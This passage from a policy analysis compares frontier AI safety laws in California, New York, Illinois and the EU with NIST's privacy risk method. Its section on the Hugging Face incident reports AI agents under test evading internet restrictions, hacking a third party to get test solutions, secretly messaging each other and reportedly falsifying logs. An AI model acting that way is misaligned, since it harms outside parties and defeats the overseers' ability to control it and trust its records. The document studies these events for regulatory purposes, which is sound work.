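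A large developer must write a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. One subject is how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. In outline, this is a risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Other subjects include the safeguards that follow from those assessments, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must also describe how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively itself.

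SB 53 sets almost no minimum for any of these ten subjects, so a cautious framework and a permissive one could both cover them all. The developer has to explain its thresholds but can set them at any level. It also has to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but the act doesn't name any.

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarize the catastrophic risk assessments that the developer carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the framework required. The developer can include this information in a system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model.

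The framework therefore determines much of what the report contains. If a developer's framework doesn't require a particular test, the developer has no result to summarize. The act requires only summaries of the assessments, and the developer may redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

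**Internal use.** A company can use a powerful model for months before offering it to anyone else, without having to publish a transparency report. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. They are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public can't compare them with what the company publishes. The act does not specify how often developers must carry out the assessments themselves, and the office has no express power to demand the full versions.

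Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Both rules exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The rules are useful against an assessment that hides a known result but much weaker against an optimistic estimate, because a developer that chose a favorable but defensible method can argue that its statement was reasonable.

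Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The act does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one, and no authority has to approve it. Nor does the text clearly prevent a developer from lowering a threshold, releasing a model the next day and publishing the change four weeks later. This would be legally risky, though, because the transparency report is due at release and must not mislead readers about the framework.

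A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or violates its own framework. Critics alleged that OpenAI had violated its framework after it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. A single fine is therefore unlikely to outweigh the commercial value of a release, but a finding that a company broke its own safety rules could seriously damage its reputation.

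The act doesn't list taking too much risk as a violation. Its opening findings say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care," but the sections that bind developers contain no duty of care. A developer could accurately report that its model poses a serious catastrophic risk and release it anyway, as long as its framework permitted the release. The developer might still face claims under other laws, such as a suit over actual injuries.

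SB 53 succeeded a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the SB 1047 provisions that the legislature left out of SB 53. The earlier bill would have required safety protocols before training began, the ability to shut a model down completely, and annual independent audits. Its penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

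Supporters of the new approach see a reason to leave so much to developers. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about risks that change faster than legislators can write detailed rules. In this account, companies with the relevant expertise design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. This resembles the argument for collaborative governance in privacy law. But the statute is much more specific about what companies must do than about verification, and the report concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

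California can adjust the law's coverage, but only slowly. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two groups of developers. The legislature would then have to adopt any change.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York nearly enacted an outside standard. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

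Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with one modeled on SB 53 and removed the prohibition. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to disclose their assessments and follow their own frameworks, and it uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Descriptions that mention a $100 million threshold for computing costs refer to the original version.

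The remaining differences mostly concern supervision. New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects, while California requires only a description of their approach. Large developers in New York also need the state's agreement to send their internal-use summaries less often than every three months. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days.

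New York also puts an office within the Department of Financial Services in charge of implementing the act. The office can issue regulations, may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, and could require developers to send it their frameworks. This power could matter more than any single difference in the text, because the office could respond if the first frameworks are too vague. But the power is meant to promote safety and transparency through information, and the act doesn't expressly allow the office to set a maximum level of risk or to forbid a release because an assessment went badly.

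From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This is the only condition on operating. It resembles a license, but the statement contains the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and nothing about the safety of its models. A developer that forgot to file would be operating unlawfully and could owe $1,000 a day, but an alarming risk assessment would not stop a developer with a current statement from operating.

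The maximum penalty for the main violations is $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. As in California, the attorney general brings the case, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. The final version omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

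### Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. Its definitions, thresholds and list of subjects a framework must cover are nearly identical to California's. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the law's main innovation as an annual audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires of frontier developers.

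From January 1, 2027, large developers in Illinois must file a disclosure statement similar to New York's and renew it every year. Whistleblower protections start the same day. The requirements to have a framework and commission an audit begin on January 1, 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no separate start date for the transparency report, so developers will apparently owe these reports from January 2027, a year before Illinois requires the framework whose assessments the reports must summarize. This may make little difference in practice, because California already requires the same developers to have a framework.

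Illinois requires developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can check their claims more easily. Internal-use summaries go to the state's emergency management agency and are confidential. The audit gives at least one outsider access to unredacted material, but *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the auditor's task as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. The law makes it harder for developers to ignore their frameworks, but it adds no rule on how demanding a framework must be, so an auditor could find that a developer had fully complied with a weak one.

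The Illinois General Assembly adopted New York's maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and also made it a violation not to have an audit. Only the attorney general can bring these cases.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively created a national compliance standard, because the developers they cover operate in all three. A developer has good reason to write one framework that satisfies all three laws. But none of the states sets a minimum level of safety, so this common standard mainly determines which documents a developer produces and whether it has to honor its commitments.

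### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the US state laws. Providers can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold. The Act sets no revenue threshold. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance.

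Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models using standardized methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The EU AI Act's duty to mitigate is its most important difference from the American laws. The duty concerns the risk itself, so a provider with complete paperwork and poor safeguards could be violating the act. Article 55 holds providers to an outside standard but does not define how much risk may remain after mitigation, so someone has to decide case by case what is adequate.

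The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies some of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards are available, while companies that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers the duties in Article 55, and Meta declined to sign.

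A company that signs this chapter agrees to write a framework and give access to it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each model, the company must identify the systemic risks, analyze them, and compare them with acceptance criteria it set in advance. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting the model, or not releasing it.

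The company normally has to give the AI Office a detailed Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the company must document its analysis, summarize test results, explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The public gets only summaries of signatories' frameworks and Model Reports, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

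A bad result can therefore block a release under the Code, but the company defines what counts as a bad result. Taken alone, this part of the Code works like the American duty to follow one's own framework. The hypothetical developer whose filters stopped 90 percent of dangerous requests could still have set its acceptance criterion at 85 percent. The difference is that the Commission can conclude that a company with lenient criteria has failed to assess or mitigate the risk properly, even if the company applied those criteria faithfully.

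Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to act on such a conclusion. It can demand documents and information. It can also evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code. If the Commission's evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concerns, it can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

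The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include breaching the act's duties, supplying incorrect or misleading information, refusing access to a model, and failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. The Code is voluntary, so breaking it is not a separate offense, but a signatory that departs from it loses its simplest way of showing that it meets Article 55. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

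These powers bring the EU closest to an outside standard, but their effect depends on how the Commission uses them. If it mainly checks that each Model Report has the right sections, developers will have little reason to do more than fill them in. If developers expect it to examine their judgments about risk, Article 55 could influence them as vague US privacy rules influenced the officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed.

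### Federal action and the future of the state laws

No US federal statute requires these assessments. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at curbing state AI laws, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the RAISE Act could face a challenge from the Justice Department. No court appears to have ruled against any of the three frontier laws by early December 2026. Some of the federal effort has targeted other state laws. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a federal proposal focused on a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state had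 already repealed.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the more serious threat to these laws is an act of Congress. Two drafts from 2026 would have very different effects:

- In June, two House members, one from each party, released a proposal that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." Depending on how courts read that phrase, it could suspend much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted.
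- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. This would be an outside standard, and a stronger one than any state has adopted.

The states have prepared for federal rules to some extent. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York can also let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting rules by meeting an equivalent federal requirement. Illinois allows a federal regime to substitute for its whole act, but only if that regime includes comparable independent audits. A federal law requiring only disclosure would not qualify, although Congress could still override the Illinois act directly.

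Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Developers therefore have to prepare for the New York and Illinois requirements that begin on January 1.

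## Scope: which system and which activities are assessed

Before estimating risks, someone has to set the system boundary, which separates the operations an assessment covers from those it leaves out. Organizations using PRAM set this boundary themselves, and frontier developers set much of theirs under the new laws. The choice partly determines the result, because the assessment doesn't score harms that arise outside the boundary.

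### The newspaper and the advertising network

In PRAM, the data map in worksheet 2 sets the boundary of the assessment. Balsa observes that the obvious way to draw this map is to include the processes an organization controls or deals with directly and leave out other organizations' systems. This is defensible because a newspaper, for example, knows little about how an advertising network works internally and can't redesign it, although it may have some influence as a business partner.

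Suppose the analyst at the news site maps only the site's own operations. A reader opens an article about diabetes, and the site passes on a record of the visit. People read about diabetes for many reasons, so the record alone reveals little about the reader, and the analyst could honestly score the risk as low.

Now suppose the map includes the network. Its records show that the same browser also visited a shop that sells glucose meters, a forum for newly diagnosed patients and a site that compares life insurance. Each of these sites could call its own record harmless, but the combined profile suggests that the reader has diabetes and is looking for insurance. The cookie, which is the same in both assessments, also influences the advertisements that readers see on other publishers' sites. Balsa argues that a true evaluation would have to consider the whole web of trackers and, ultimately,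 what targeted advertising does to society.

Balsa acknowledges that the wider map makes it hard to separate one publisher's contribution from everyone else's. If the newspaper removes its cookie, the network still has data from many other sites, and its profile of the reader may hardly change. The same is true of every publisher, so each can rate its own contribution as negligible even though together they make the tracking possible. An auditor who objects to the narrow map can't easily say what score the wider one should produce.

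An analyst can also miss a risk by dividing a system into very small pieces. Balsa gives the example of birth date, sex and ZIP code. Each rarely identifies anyone by itself, but the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that the three together could uniquely identify up to 87 percent of Americans. Over 80 years there are about 29,000 possible birth dates, and so about 58,000 combinations of birth date and sex. In a ZIP code with 10,000 residents, most people therefore have a combination that no other resident shares.

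An analyst who scored the release of each of these facts in a separate row of PRAM's table could correctly enter three low risks, but their sum would not show that the records identify people. The analyst would have to assess the combination as a separate risk.

NIST was aware of the boundary problem. Brooks and colleagues call determining a system's boundary "an important consideration" because privacy concerns can arise wherever the system processes personal information, from collection to disposal. They note that the boundary often follows the scope of the authorization to operate the system, and warn that processing outside that scope can also raise privacy concerns. An auditor could cite this warning to object to the newspaper's narrow map. But the warning doesn't specify how far a map must extend, and the newspaper could plausibly answer that it left out the network because it had no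 way to inspect it.

### Boundary choices in frontier AI assessments

Balsa's example concerns personal data, so applying it to AI models is an inference. Still, frontier developers face at least four similar choices: whether to assess a model alone or with the tools and other agents it works with, whether to start at public release or earlier, which updates need a new assessment, and whether to consider how a release affects competitors. California's law is the best guide to what the US states have settled, because New York and Illinois largely copied its definitions.

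A language model on its own only produces text. Developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and let it carry out tasks in many steps as an agent. They may also run hundreds of agents at once. An assessment of the model alone can therefore miss abilities that only the complete system has. Similarly, the record of one visit to a newspaper's website reveals little until the network combines it with other records.

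Under SB 53, developers can't define these combinations out of scope. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, the law disregards harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. But the law doesn't specify which tools a developer must connect during testing, how many agents it must run together or how much computing time it must give them. A developer could test a model without internet access, find little danger, and accurately report the result. In the EU, the Commission could object to such a test on the grounds that evaluations must reflect the state of the art.

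The second choice is when the assessment starts. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as releasing it, but the specific duties are narrower. A model that stays inside the company doesn't trigger a transparency report. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. It must also cover the review that precedes "extensive" internal use, but the law lets the developer decide what counts as extensive.

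An earlier version of SB 53 would have made assessments of internal use public, instead of having developers send the state confidential summaries. According to the committee's analysis, legislators removed this requirement to address opposition. SB 53 doesn't require developers to complete an assessment before they start training a model or give it tools in a test. The EU's AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a prototype that a company never sells either.

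Under California's SB 53, an update needs a new transparency report only if it substantially modifies the model. The developer's framework must explain how the developer determines this, so each developer sets its own test. Suppose a developer releases ten updates in a year, and each makes the model slightly better at finding security flaws. If the developer compares each version only with the one before it, none may seem substantial, even though the tenth is far more capable than the model it originally assessed. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full assessment would reveal the change, but SB 53 doesn't require this.

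An early draft of SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, would have widened the assessment to cover possible modified versions of a model as well as the version the developer tested. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, a developer seeking to show that a model was safe had to rule out hazardous capabilities with a reasonable margin for safety and allow for modifications after training.

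The choice of whether to include effects on competitors most resembles the cookie case. If one company releases a model early, its rivals may shorten their own testing to keep up. None of the laws requires a developer to assess this effect. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident in which a frontier model does one of several specified things, so it doesn't cover general pressure on an industry. As with the newspaper, it would be hard to tell how much of the pressure came from any one company.

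SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form, unless the only other source is another AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion to dismiss a danger just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answers.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

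OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company never intended to release. To find the upper limit of their ability, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. The models were supposed to have no direct access to the internet, but they got around the restriction and broke into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test.

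OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) attributes most of the activity to the research model. Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to leave each other messages. They pooled their work across tests and achieved far more than one agent might have alone. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

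OpenAI's safeguards were strongest around the models it offered to the public. It used systems that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct in many training runs and for most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests. The company later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. An assessment of the public product could thus have given a reassuring result that did not apply to the same model in a test.

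None of this shows that OpenAI chose its boundary to get a favorable assessment. It had a technical reason to remove the filters, since a test with them in place would have measured the filters along with the model. The comparison with the newspaper is also limited, because the newspaper had difficulty examining another company's computers, while much of the activity OpenAI missed took place on its own. An internal team had noticed some of the agents' messages and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this activity was.

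### Why California's law did not require a report

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, cites Politico's reporting that the hack fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the news site Mission Local, describes a legislative hearing on August 10. At the hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, likewise told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

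The law requires developers to report four types of critical safety incident. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Two others, unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face intrusion apparently injured nobody, and no one has reported damage near the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

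The fourth type is the closest match, and it requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, but excludes such behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Pho cites an independent report by the research nonprofit METR that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so one could argue that the exclusion did not apply and the incident was reportable. The state did not reach that conclusion, though Pho's account does not identify which condition officials considered unmet.

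The models' unreleased status did not in itself rule out a report. SB 53 requires an incident report to state whether the incident was associated with internal use, so legislators clearly expected some reports about models inside the company. The main obstacle was the high level of harm required. Late in the process, legislators had narrowed the definition by limiting some types of incident to those that result in actual harm.

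State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it could have applied in several ways. No one can know whether the bill would have prevented the intrusion, and Wiener had an interest in defending it because he had opposed its veto. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

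OpenAI still had to follow its own framework, including the parts on internal use, and failing to do so would be a violation even if the incident was not reportable. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the hack. The public can't check whether OpenAI had assessed the research model's internal risks beforehand, because any summary it sent to the state is confidential.

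### OpenAI's proposal to widen the law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law the company had lobbied against the year before. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) quotes the request, which OpenAI posted on LinkedIn. The company wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development to prevent models from circumventing a company's internal controls.

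The proposal would change only the point at which the law's safeguards begin, and only for a narrow set of events. OpenAI defines a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion almost exactly, but it might not cover a model that took over a website without exposing anything confidential, or one that deceived its developer without reaching an outside system. The requested improvements to internal security would address some of these cases, but they don't include an assessment of what the model might do.

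OpenAI had also begun to do much of this voluntarily. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) that involve tools. For its later Astra model, OpenAI added a mandatory behavioral evaluation before broader internal use. A law would make such practices harder to abandon and extend them to other developers.

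That extension is also the main source of criticism. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in systems for controlling AI. Kimura warned that competitors might have to spend heavily on safety staff and monitoring, which could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI made a similar argument a year earlier, telling Newsom that early-stage companies often can't absorb compliance costs that large firms can.

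OpenAI reported that its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. But the strength of the objection depends on who would have to comply. Most of SB 53's duties fall only on large developers, so a new requirement with the same limit would not affect a small startup. The burden would be heavier if legislators applied the requirement to every company that trains a frontier model. Kimura's warning applied only if the rules eventually reached more companies, and Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they also helped OpenAI.

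Newsom responded to the incidents in September with an executive order. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, he asked experts to consider independent audits and a shutdown mechanism, but the order does not yet require the mechanism. Only the legislature can change the definitions in SB 53. In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks.

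### What a fixed scope rule would gain and miss

A legislature could take more of these decisions away from developers. For example, it could require them to assess every model above a certain size before it first runs with tools, whether or not they plan to release it. Developers would have to include the tools and the number of agents they intend to use, and repeat the assessment after a specified increase in capability.

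Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to assess its research model before the cybersecurity tests, even though it never intended to sell the model. A regulator could also check compliance more easily. Deciding whether a developer underestimated a risk takes expert judgment, but anyone with access to the assessment could see whether it included internal testing. A comparable privacy rule could require the newspaper to map every company that receives its readers' data, which would bring the advertising network into the assessment.

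The rule would be expensive for companies that train many experimental models. If each one needed a full assessment, staff might copy the previous document and change the model's name. A size threshold would also miss a smaller model that was dangerous because of its tools or training, and a company could design a model to stay just below the threshold.

A fixed list can also leave out interactions that nobody planned. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of the environments where they learned to exchange messages. An assessment limited to the intended tools and number of agents would have treated the agents as separate and missed the cooperation that made the intrusion possible. To catch it, the assessors would have had to ask what the agents could do if the separation failed. A law can require assessors to ask that, but they would still have to decide which failures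 to consider.

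## Harm categories: what counts as a harm

An assessment with a wide boundary can still miss a harm if the assessor doesn't count it as one. The news site could map the entire advertising network but consider only whether readers might lose money. It would then miss the reader who stops looking up symptoms because someone may be keeping a record. NIST wrote a catalog of harms to prompt analysts using PRAM. Frontier AI laws use legal definitions that specify in advance which harms a developer must consider and which it may ignore.

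### A catalog instead of a definition

NIST does not define privacy in its Privacy Framework or in PRAM. As Balsa notes, the framework calls privacy an "all-encompassing concept" that helps protect values such as autonomy and dignity, and cautions that these values are "not fixed, quantifiable constructs." Avoiding a definition kept the method flexible and made it more acceptable to companies that had found privacy terms vague. Balsa still considers the choice political. Each organization decides what privacy means beyond the legal minimum, and worksheet 1 includes a question about goals to advertise, which treats privacy as a product feature.

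The catalog lists problematic data actions separately from the problems they cause, so an analyst can trace one action, such as surveillance, to several problems. Suppose the advertising network's profile suggests that a reader has diabetes. If an insurer buys the profile and raises the reader's premium, the reader suffers an economic loss and perhaps discrimination. If the reader starts avoiding articles about diabetes, that is a loss of self-determination. The analyst can record each of these problems without deciding whether the profile itself violates the reader's privacy.

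Privacy scholars had used this approach before NIST. They have defined privacy as control over personal information, as limited access to a person, and as the appropriate flow of information. No definition is generally accepted, but people who disagree about what privacy is can still agree that blackmail hurts its victim. The law professor Daniel Solove classified privacy problems without settling on a definition, sorting 16 of them into four groups.

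Solove and another law professor, Danielle Citron, later examined why US courts so often fail to recognize privacy harms. Balsa summarizes several of their reasons. The loss to each person may be tiny, many companies may each contribute a little to the harm, and victims may never learn who used their data. Judges and analysts are more likely to notice such harms if they have names for them.

### How a harm can drop out

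Balsa objects that the catalog only postpones the difficulty, because dignity and autonomy are as hard to define as privacy. An organization can give these values little weight or ignore them. The news site's analyst could argue that a reader who avoids certain articles has made a free choice and lost no self-determination. An auditor could at least point to that entry in the catalog and ask why the analyst dismissed it, which would be harder without a list. But the catalog contains no definition that would settle the argument.

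A shortage of research makes it easier to dismiss a listed harm. *Review of literature relevant to data protection harms* (2022), published by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found no empirical studies of damage to law and justice. It also found gaps in the evidence on discrimination and loss of confidentiality, although theorists have written a lot about both. In surveys, far fewer people report experiencing a harm than worry about one, but some victims may not know that they were harmed. An analyst can therefore truthfully write that there is little evidence of a particular harm, even if that is because nobody has studied it.

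Harms missing from the list are even easier to overlook. Balsa reports law professor Ryan Calo's objection that a taxonomy contains only the harms society already recognizes as privacy problems and arbitrarily leaves out those it will recognize later. A taxonomy also barely covers conflicts between harms. For example, a site that checks its users' identities to prevent impersonation collects more data about everyone.

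New technology can quickly create new harms. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023) analyzes 321 documented incidents and identifies 12 broad privacy risks that AI has created or made worse. One of the new risks is deepfake pornography, which puts a real person's likeness into fabricated sexual images. PRAM's 2019 catalog has no entry for it, but an analyst could reasonably file it under "distortion" or "appropriation." Vague entries are easy to evade, but they can also cover harms that NIST did not foresee.

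Some consequences don't fit the catalog well because they affect society as a whole, while NIST defines a problematic data action by its adverse effect on individuals. Balsa discusses AOL's release of supposedly anonymous search records, from which two *New York Times* journalists identified several people. A better analysis might have predicted the re-identification. But the release may also have made people who had never used AOL wary of search engines in general, and no one knows how to measure that effect. The closest entry in the catalog is "loss of trust," which an analyst could easily read as covering only AOL's customers.

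A harm can also be on the list but too small to count. Balsa uses the term risk accretion for the gradual erosion of privacy that occurs when organizations dismiss one negligible risk after another, across many people or over many years. Suppose a company's data sharing raises prices enough to cost each of 10 million people 50 cents. The total is $5 million, but under PRAM, the analyst must consider a typical individual, for whom 50 cents is trivial. If 200 companies do the same, each person loses $100, yet every company can accurately report a trivial harm. Adding more harms to the catalog wouldn't solve this problem, because economic loss is already included.

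### Catastrophic risk in the US state laws

California's definition of catastrophic risk is far more specific than anything in PRAM's catalog. Under SB 53, in AGORA's copy, a risk must meet all of these conditions:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material."
- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
- The harm kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes property losses above $1 billion.
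- The harm arises from "a single incident."
- In that incident, the model does at least one of three things. It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision," it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

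The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists the amount of harm and the model's conduct as alternative criteria for a catastrophic risk, but the statute requires both. A risk that a model will help someone poison ten people with a nerve agent is not catastrophic under the statute, because too few people would be harmed. A risk that a model will swing an election through personalized persuasion is not catastrophic either, because persuasion is not on the statute's list of conduct.

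Property includes intangible property, so stolen trade secrets could count toward the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't. The act also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity.

The New York State Legislature and the Illinois General Assembly adopted almost the same wording, including the exclusions. New York's original bill was narrower, covering a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's conduct was a "substantial factor" in it. The 2026 amendment replaced this causation test and so extended the definition to less direct contributions, although it weakened the act in other ways.

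### Systemic risk in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
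- harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The signatory must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and concentration of power. Such a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies and people who use the model. The signatory makes that judgment first, but the Commission can disagree.

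The specified risks limit what developers can leave out. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the Code's requirements with developers' frameworks, two of which changed their treatment of manipulation in 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks its framework tracks, leaving it to usage policies and other measures, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. The US state laws allow either choice, but both companies signed the Code, so in the EU they have to assess manipulation regardless of how their frameworks classify it.

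### Three test cases

Suppose AI agents break into 400 companies over a year and cause $5 million in damage at each. The $2 billion total is twice the US threshold, but no single break-in comes close to it. A developer would have to assess this risk under the state laws only if the campaign counted as a single incident. The statutes don't define "incident," so a state attorney general could argue that the campaign was one, most plausibly if the agents got into all 400 companies through one flaw in shared software.

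The attacks could also fall outside the definition if criminals chose the targets and supervised the agents closely, because the model would then arguably be acting under meaningful human oversight. The same reasoning could exclude even a single attack that caused $2 billion in damage.

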